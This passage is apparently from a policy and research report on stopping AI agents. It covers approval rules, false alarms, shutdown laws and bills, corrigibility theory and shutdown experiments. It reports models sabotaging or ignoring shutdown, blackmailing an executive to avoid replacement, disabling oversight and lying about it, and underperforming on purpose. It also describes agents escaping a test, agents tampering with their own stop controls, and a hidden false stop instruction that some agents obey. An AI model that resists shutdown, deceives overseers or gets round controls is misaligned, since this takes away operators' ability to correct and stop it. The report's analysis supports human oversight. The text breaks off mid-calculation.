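If a stop requires two approvals, the risk is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That is roughly 100 times lower than if any one person could order a stop. In this emergency, requiring two approvals would delay the stop by five minutes, during which the faulty payer from the accounts-payable example would submit 15 more payments.

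The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent, but they often aren't. One phishing campaign could compromise two approvers' accounts, or an attacker could add a new approver. BleepingComputer's source said the Stryker attackers used one administrator's account to create another with full powers. Changes to the list of approvers therefore need two approvals as well.

Intune can require a second administrator to approve a change, but this protection isn't designed for emergencies. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, the system doesn't notify approvers of a new request, so the requester has to contact them, then return after approval and click "Complete". Unfinished requests expire after three days. Requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles can also cause a deadlock if nobody can approve the change that would give the approvers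 their powers. These delays are acceptable for wiping laptops but too long for stopping an agent that is making payments.

### Limiting what one command can do

A company can avoid much of this delay by separating the power to pause agents from the power to delete them. Once the company regains control, it can restart 10,000 agents that an attacker paused, but if the attacker deleted their memory and settings, recovery could take weeks, as it did at Stryker. In *Agents of Chaos*, one false name was enough to trigger a shutdown, a deletion and a change of administrator, and separate permissions would have limited the damage.

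Paused agents still take up storage, and anyone who can lift the pause can restart them. Their credentials also stay valid unless the operator revokes them. Revocation is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible, because the company can issue new credentials afterwards, but doing so for thousands of agents may take days.

A limit on how many devices or agents one person can affect per hour would also help. If Stryker's attackers had been able to wipe only 100 devices an hour, they would have wiped 300 in three hours instead of a reported 80,000. But under the same limit, an operator would need 100 hours to stop 10,000 faulty agents. It makes sense to limit deletion strictly and pausing much more loosely, and to require a second person's approval to exceed either limit.

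Logs make it easier to identify who ordered a stop and to reverse the stop, though they don't prevent misuse. They need to be kept on a separate system where administrators can't edit them, because both insiders and attackers may try to hide what they did. Reading the logs also takes staff time.

### False alarms

Automatic stops can do harm without any attacker. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs a day, and its monitor wrongly stops 0.01% of sound jobs. That is

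100,000 × 0.0001 = 10

wrongful stops a day, or 3,650 a year. If each takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend five hours a day on them.

A monitor that wrongly stops 0.01% of 100,000 sound jobs a day makes 10 false stops. If one other job a day is really faulty and the monitor always catches it, only one stop in 11 is correct, and staff may start restarting jobs without looking closely. The 0.01% also has to be the error rate for a whole job. If the monitor checks each job 100 times and has a 0.01% chance of error at each check, it will stop about 995 sound jobs a day.

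The company could require flags from two monitors before stopping a job. If the second monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound jobs, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, wrongful stops fall to one every ten days. But if the second monitor misses 10% of faulty jobs, those jobs keep running.

Attackers can also trigger false alarms. If a monitor stops any agent that reads suspicious instructions, a supplier could halt a customer's accounts-payable deployment by hiding such instructions in an invoice. If the monitor stopped work only on that invoice, the supplier could disrupt much less.

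### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

People disagree about whether a stop should need less authority than a restart. The main argument for making stops easier is that a mistaken pause usually does less harm than letting a dangerous system run. Aviation regulators make stopping easier than restarting. *The Law of Stop* describes how the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The regulator lifted the ban 20 months later, and each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

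The case against making systems easier to stop is strongest where stopping is dangerous or expensive. In California's oil refineries, any employee can recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one, because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. People also misuse controls that are easy to trigger. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delays, or about 19 minutes each.

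The harm from a shutdown can also continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government then issued another to the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

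Attackers can exploit a system in which stopping AI agents takes much less authority than restarting them. Suppose one person can pause the accounts-payable deployment, but a restart needs two approvals and takes 30 minutes. An attacker with one stolen account could pause it once an hour and keep it paused half the time.

It seems reasonable to let one person pause a single run, but to require two approvals to stop every agent in the company or to interrupt work that can't safely stop halfway. Restarting after a real fault should require evidence that someone has fixed it. After a confirmed false alarm, approval from one person other than whoever ordered the pause could be enough. The company could also suspend an account's power to pause after three false stops in a day, though the account holder would then need a colleague's help to stop a real fault.

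## Laws, bills and contracts on who holds the off switch

The company that runs an agent can stop it, but so can its bank, its model's developer and its cloud provider, because each can withdraw something the agent needs. A government can order any of them to do so. The law on who may give that order is mostly unsettled. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems, California had only proposed one, and the EU's main duty on stop controls did not yet apply.

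### Six layers that can stop an agent

The table compares the layers, with speeds counted from the moment someone decides to act. Two speeds come from reported cases: OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a research job within 35 seconds, and the US government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a model in June 2026. The others are rough estimates.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can cut | Speed | What else stops |
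|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that deploys the agent | Its own runs, queues and schedules | Processes, credentials and queued work | Seconds, or until a token expires | Little, if it can single out the faulty run |
| Tool or account provider, such as a bank | Requests through that account | The account | Minutes | Everything else that uses the account |
| Model developer | Requests to the model, by customer | Model output | Under a minute | The customer's other agents, if they share a key |
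| Cloud provider | Machines, traffic and bills | Machines and network connections | Minutes | Everything the customer runs in that cloud account |
| Chip | Load on the hardware | Computation | Seconds, for whoever runs the server | All other work on the same chips |
| Government | What companies and the public report | Nothing directly | 90 minutes or more | Every user of the service it orders off |

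Chip makers don't usually keep a remote off switch for the chips they sell, so in practice whoever runs the servers controls shutdown at the chip level.

Suppose the accounts-payable company rents its machines from a cloud provider, and its agents use a model that runs on the developer's AI chips. At 16:05, only one of the three parties acts.

| Who acts | $18,400 payment at 16:20 | Nightly job at 02:00 | Shipment |
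|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Stops, if the operator pauses the payment worker | Stops, if the operator disables the schedule | The supplier decides |
| The bank, by freezing the account | Stops, and so do salaries | Starts, but can't pay anyone | Goes ahead |
| The model developer, by refusing the company's requests | Goes out | Starts, but can't plan | Goes ahead |
| The cloud provider, by suspending the account | Waits in the queue, and may go out when the account reopens | Doesn't start during the suspension | Goes ahead |
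| Whoever runs the AI chips, by switching them off | Goes out, because the payment worker doesn't need them | Starts, but can't plan | Goes ahead, unless the supplier's agent needs the same chips |
| A government, with 90 minutes to comply | Goes out 75 minutes before the deadline | Depends on which company gets the order | Probably goes ahead |

Only the company can stop all its own work without interrupting anything else, but it has to act in several places. The bank is a good backup for stopping payments because it doesn't depend on the company's network or staff. The model developer can act quickly but may still fail to stop the payment.

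Commercial products mostly give these controls to the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs from separate hardware, which should make it harder for an agent to disable. But quarantining an agent wouldn't recall a payment that had already left the sandbox. The paper also mentions Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages the identities agents use to log in. Disabling an identity has a similar limit, because the payment worker has its own credential and the supplier has already accepted its request.

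### How the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic carried it out. The department used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners, rather than a law about AI.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A second version, Mythos 5, had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't separate users by nationality. According to *The Law of Stop*, access to Fable 5 began to return on 30 June, and Anthropic offered it worldwide again on 1 July.

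The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI issued a week earlier didn't provide one, and its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

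The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours if the developer complies. It is poor evidence about stopping agents, because the order covered only access to the model and left customers' queued messages and scheduled jobs in place.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the U.S. federal government an explicit power to order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

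The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The accounts-payable company would not be covered, because it uses AI only for its own invoices. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

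The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

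The last item has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover minor failures. But the response must be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending one account. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, which the company would carry out itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

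A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would be severe for a company that only just qualifies, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) could pay it and still keep most of its revenue. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, and that threat would probably matter more to such a company.

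The bill was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it isn't clear that it would have covered the break-in. The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from all four kinds of incident, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers systems that companies offer to others, which may not include an unreleased model. Congress could narrow the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

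The bill also focuses on the model. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through audits, inspections or similar checks. Unless the order specifically covered programs the model had started, a company could pass all of these checks while those programs kept running on customers' machines.

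### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the company. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that one objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

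Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), it would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence or can subvert shutdown commands, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, while WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he announced plans to introduce it.

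The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government wouldn't have to wait for an incident, as it would under the AI Kill Switch Act. As introduced, the bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors later proposed keeping state laws that protect people more, but had not published new bill text by 26 November.

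WLRN also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September. It would have the standards agency NIST write guidelines for finding and tracking agents. An order to stop an agent is of little use if nobody knows where the agent is running, so this bill may complement the others.

### California's shutdown proposal

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. He returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require any company to install a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

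Their report proposes that the state be able to order an immediate halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order.

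CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists two recommendations. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Requiring a demonstration is better than only requiring a switch, because a demonstration can reveal that the switch doesn't work. It would prove more if developers had to stop a model's running agents as well as the model itself.

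None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom announced that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December, which leaves them about 16 days. If they miss that target, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

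### Two powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers local and central control in separate articles. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, but probably not paying invoices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

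*The Law of Stop* objects that the article doesn't settle who may stop a system, when they may do it or what counts as a safe state. In a distributed deployment, it also matters what the stop button is connected to, because a button that ends the orchestrator looks like a stop control even if the subagents keep running.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's original timetable, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request, so the process seems better suited to a model with a persistent flaw than to an agent that is already causing harm.

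### Central or local control

The best argument for central control is that a company may be unable or unwilling to stop its own system. Shutting down a popular model costs its developer revenue, while much of the harm may fall on other people. California's proposal is based on this argument, since the state would step in only when a developer can't or won't contain the danger. A government can also collect reports from many companies and notice a pattern that none of them can see alone.

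Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could act fast enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power or create new problems with it. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require and stop competing on safety. His concern about speed is convincing for incidents that last minutes, but less so for those that last days. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days in July before OpenAI began stopping them. But a government order would have helped only if officials had known about the agents, and OpenAI itself hadn't yet made the connection.

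Central control also makes customers depend on decisions about other people's agents. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on a model the government might order shut down. In the accounts-payable example, an order like the one in June could stop a sound deployment and leave genuine invoices unpaid. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring companies to be able to move such customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Customers can also prepare by testing their agents with a second provider's model, but switching providers automatically could undo a legitimate stop.

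Openly released weights weaken any shutdown power that works through the developer, since other people already have copies. The AI Kill Switch Act could still apply to a company that hosts such a model and earns enough from it, because a covered company doesn't have to be the developer. It wouldn't apply to someone who runs the model on their own servers without offering it to anyone else.

The June order took Fable 5 away from users around the world because one US company controlled access to it. The US government would have had much less influence over a model hosted abroad by a foreign company. Companies in other countries can lose a US model overnight through an order they can't appeal, and their governments may have no way to stop a US model that is causing harm except by blocking access to it.

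It seems best to let local operators act first and keep central powers for when those operators fail. An operator can stop one faulty run among thousands, but a government usually has to act through a company that sees much less of the context.

### Proposals in "The Law of Stop"

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume.

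Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using rules he had set in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. The exact proportions are uncertain because they depend on language models' judgements about what could have happened. But the result for agentic systems fits the accounts-payable example, where the operator has the right to stop the company's own agents but no single control that ends all their work.

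Perez proposes reforms in two layers. The first is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system. It includes a duty to keep agentic systems stoppable at each point where a stop is possible, emergency authority over infrastructure, and regulators' and independent evaluators' access to evidence. The second provides safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

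The duty to maintain a stop at each point is the most useful of these for distributed deployments, because it would cover credentials and tools as well as models. It would be expensive to enforce, since each point may belong to a different company. A law would have to specify who coordinates the companies. Otherwise, each could truthfully report that its own switch worked while the task continued elsewhere.

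### Revoking an agent's legal authority

Technical revocation stops a service from accepting an agent's requests, but whether the agent's earlier promises still bind the company is a separate legal question. Courts have been reluctant to let companies blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. If the accounts-payable orchestrator had authority when it sent the supplier a request at 16:04, withdrawing that authority at 16:05 probably wouldn't release the company from the result.

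Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to connect the two kinds of authority. A registry ties each agent to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Machine-readable legal documents, which they call smart legal instruments, set out what the agent may do. Software checks these documents while the agent runs and can also take account of the laws in force at that moment.

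Under this design, withdrawing an agent's instrument should make later checks fail, including checks by other companies. That could help with the supplier's shipment, the one part of the example that no other control reaches. If the supplier's system checked the instrument immediately before releasing the goods, the check would fail because the orchestrator no longer had authority, and the system could hold the shipment.

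Like any checkpoint, AULA can't control an agent whose actions bypass it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which would reduce the gap if most large companies did it.

Companies can get part of the benefit from ordinary contracts. The accounts-payable company could require its supplier to check for a cancellation before any irreversible step, and to confirm the outcome of each request by its run number. Its contract with the model developer could require notice before a suspension, except in an emergency. But if the supplier ignored a cancellation, the contract would only give the company a claim for damages after the shipment had gone.

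## Experiments and arguments on whether infrastructure can replace a willing agent

Laws and contracts can require a company to stop an agent, but they can't make the agent cooperate. Most of the controls described so far are meant to work without its cooperation. If they worked well enough, agents wouldn't need to be corrigible.

### The case for a stop that needs no cooperation

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that infrastructure can stop an unwilling model because a model can act only through its harness. The model's resistance to shutdown has no effect unless the harness carries it out. The harness is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs.

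The operator doesn't need to know why the agent is misbehaving. In the accounts-payable deployment, withholding a lease stops the payer whether it has a bug, follows an attacker's instructions or resists shutdown. Khan found that an external gate held back an action caused by a hidden instruction just as it held back any other action.

Infrastructure is also easier to test than willingness, since an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. If an agent obeys 1,000 shutdown requests in a row during testing, we can be 95% confident that its refusal rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations that resemble the tests.

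### What the case depends on

The argument depends on complete mediation. This is realistic for a payment worker with one connection to a bank but much harder for a coding agent, because a program it writes may do nothing until an employee installs it a week later.

The operator also needs a complete registry, and a resisting agent would try to stay off both the registry and any list used to check it.

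Someone must also notice the problem in time and be willing to act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although the danger was visible and using the button required no permission or expertise. The man died ten days later. People who supervise AI agents have a harder job, because they watch a process that rarely needs them and tend to defer to it even when it is wrong. Perez also cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and denied it, or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, so the operator's evidence may be unreliable.

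Finally, the agent must have no influence over the controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents replaced the message board that the company had taken offline. An agent that can edit the deployment's configuration may be able to change its own stop controls. An agent could also persuade the operator not to order a stop, in which case none of the controls would be used.

### Soares and colleagues' requirements for a willing agent

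Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what an agent would have to want in order to accept shutdown. They considered an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and that has a shutdown button. They set five requirements for the function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
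3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns 50 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 150, the agent gains by provoking someone into pressing the button, perhaps by doing damage.

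Utility indifference is meant to remove an agent's incentives to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction that makes its expected score the same as it would have been without the press.

But this method fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the orchestrator can build a payment subagent with or without a stop control. The control slows the subagent slightly, so the normal score is 99 with it and 100 without it. The shutdown rules subtract a million points if someone presses the button and the subagent keeps running. The correction cancels that penalty, so the orchestrator still expects one more point without the control and leaves it out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in score and however large the penalty.

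An agent built this way could shut down willingly and leave behind subagents that nobody can stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that another version of utility indifference also failed to preserve shutdown in subagents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets the other four requirements, with an extension for newly created agents. Even if the method works, developers would still have to train a model to pursue the modified goal.

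Soares and colleagues also argue against relying on restraints. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than its creators might find a way around limits that looked solid to them. This objection is strong for such a system but much weaker for today's simpler agents. Soares and colleagues also say that simple, less powerful agents are straightforward to program to shut down.

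Researchers dispute whether agents would resist shutdown by default. The philosopher Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that a request to stop changes what the agent should expect, because if a person urgently asks it to stop, carrying on is probably more dangerous than it thought. An agent that cares about human preferences would then have a reason to comply, but this reply doesn't help with an agent that doesn't care about them.

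### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns similar reasoning into a calculation. In the game, an agent wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent has a batch of payments ready. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the batch is sound and would save the company $10,000 in late fees, and a 40% chance that it contains duplicates that would cost $5,000. The operator can tell which is true.

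| Agent's choice | Batch is sound (60%) | Batch is faulty (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | +$10,000 | −$5,000 | +$4,000 |
| Propose and wait | +$10,000 | $0 | +$6,000 |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is worth $2,000 more than paying at once, because the operator blocks the batch only if it is faulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

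Human error weakens this result. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the batch is sound or faulty, waiting is worth $6,000 − $8,000q. The agent does better by bypassing the operator if the error rate is above 25%. If the agent is 99% sure that the batch is sound, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people mostly make mistakes about unimportant choices, but it has the same trade-off. As an example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

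*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game assumes that the agent already wants what is best for the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls making such an agent a difficult open problem. An agent with the wrong goal could resist being stopped even if it were unsure how best to achieve that goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

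Operators who have good logs and practise in drills make fewer mistakes, so an agent that wants what is best has more reason to defer to them.

### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

In the off-switch game, the agent makes one decision. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also learn from being stopped in the past. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when several such agents learn together.

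In one example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps both cars moving, and Adam is then afraid to use his brake even though it still works.

To prevent this, El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions don't stop agents from exploring every option, and that what an agent learns from an experience doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are. Agents that can see every other agent's actions can meet both requirements under fairly realistic conditions. Agents that see only their own actions can't, because they learn from others' interrupted behavior without knowing it was interrupted. They can meet the requirements if they are able to detect interruptions and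 exclude the affected experiences from learning.

Many deployed language-model agents don't learn as they work, but developers may train later models on records of their runs. It would be sensible to mark every run that an operator stopped, so that developers can exclude it or at least check what a model learns from it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They were correcting newspaper stories about a "big red button" for AI. They were roughly right about one program on one machine, because a Linux administrator can kill a process and all its descendants with a single command. But they assume that an interruption reaches the agent and changes its next action, and their model doesn't include queues, borrowed credentials or outside services.

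Later engineering evidence contradicts the remark for distributed deployments. Khan found that stop controls failed in all six agent frameworks tested, and when OpenAI's Control Room stops a job, the job's other programs keep running. Theories of willing agents often assume a working shutdown button, so they aren't evidence that the infrastructure is easy to build.

### Shutdown experiments in 2025

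Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published an early test in May 2025. Models solved simple maths problems one at a time, with instructions that warned them their machine might shut down before they finished and asked them to allow it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade ran the test 100 times per model. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. The other models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, always complied.

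A larger study by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade used a similar task with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. An explicit instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above any other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Perez notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

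The main criticism is that the models had conflicting instructions, because they had a task to finish and nothing suggested that the shutdown was more than an obstacle to it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a one-week replication project, says that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when the team explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, even though that reason was the model's replacement by a more capable system.

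This criticism is convincing about motive, since a model that wanted to survive would have little reason to comply after such an explanation. It is less reassuring for an operator, who may send a short, unclear command in an emergency, and the payments go out whether the agent is protecting itself or has misunderstood.

A 2025 Anthropic study, described in *The Law of Stop*, tested a more extreme situation. Models in a simulated company faced replacement and could blackmail the executive responsible. Five leading models chose blackmail in 79–96% of runs. In a 2026 benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, one of the lowest among the kinds of misalignment measured. Both results depend heavily on the chosen situations, so neither is an estimate of how often deployed agents resist.

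### Compliance tests on newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a broader test of newer models in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's digital signature checked.

Thornley and other researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks and on 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They tried six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

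They also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Obeyed a hidden false request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
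| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, no model reliably obeyed genuine requests while ignoring false ones (last two columns). Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests but also obeyed most false ones, while Qwen ignored every false request but also nearly half the genuine ones. The check greatly reduced non-compliance for most models, although the tests with and without it also differed in size and in the wording of the requests. Much of what looks like unwillingness may therefore be reasonable doubt about who sent the request.

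In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. In about 18% of the failures for which the researchers classified a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option, which may be a simple mistake. These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be what caused the behavior.

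In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused, and usually just continued the task. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures, which is another reason to check whether the work has ended.

Even a low rate of noncompliance matters in a large deployment. If 0.3% of 10,000 agents ignored a stop request, 30 would keep working. Infrastructure could stop that many, but only if the operator could find them.

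Biyani and colleagues also checked how easily other models could recognise the tests as evaluations. Two AI judges gave the benchmark tests an average score above 0.94 for looking like an evaluation. The developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as real deployment records, so their results are probably the most realistic.

The tests cover only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending one would score as fully compliant. The benchmark tests also didn't execute the models' commands, so a "stop" response didn't show that any process had ended. All the tasks involved software, so agents that handle payments might behave differently.

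### How one failure can cause the other

A company with fairly willing agents and fairly good infrastructure might expect the combination to be very safe. Suppose an agent fails to comply with 5% of stop requests, and the infrastructure fails in 2% of stops. If the failures are independent, both happen in

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

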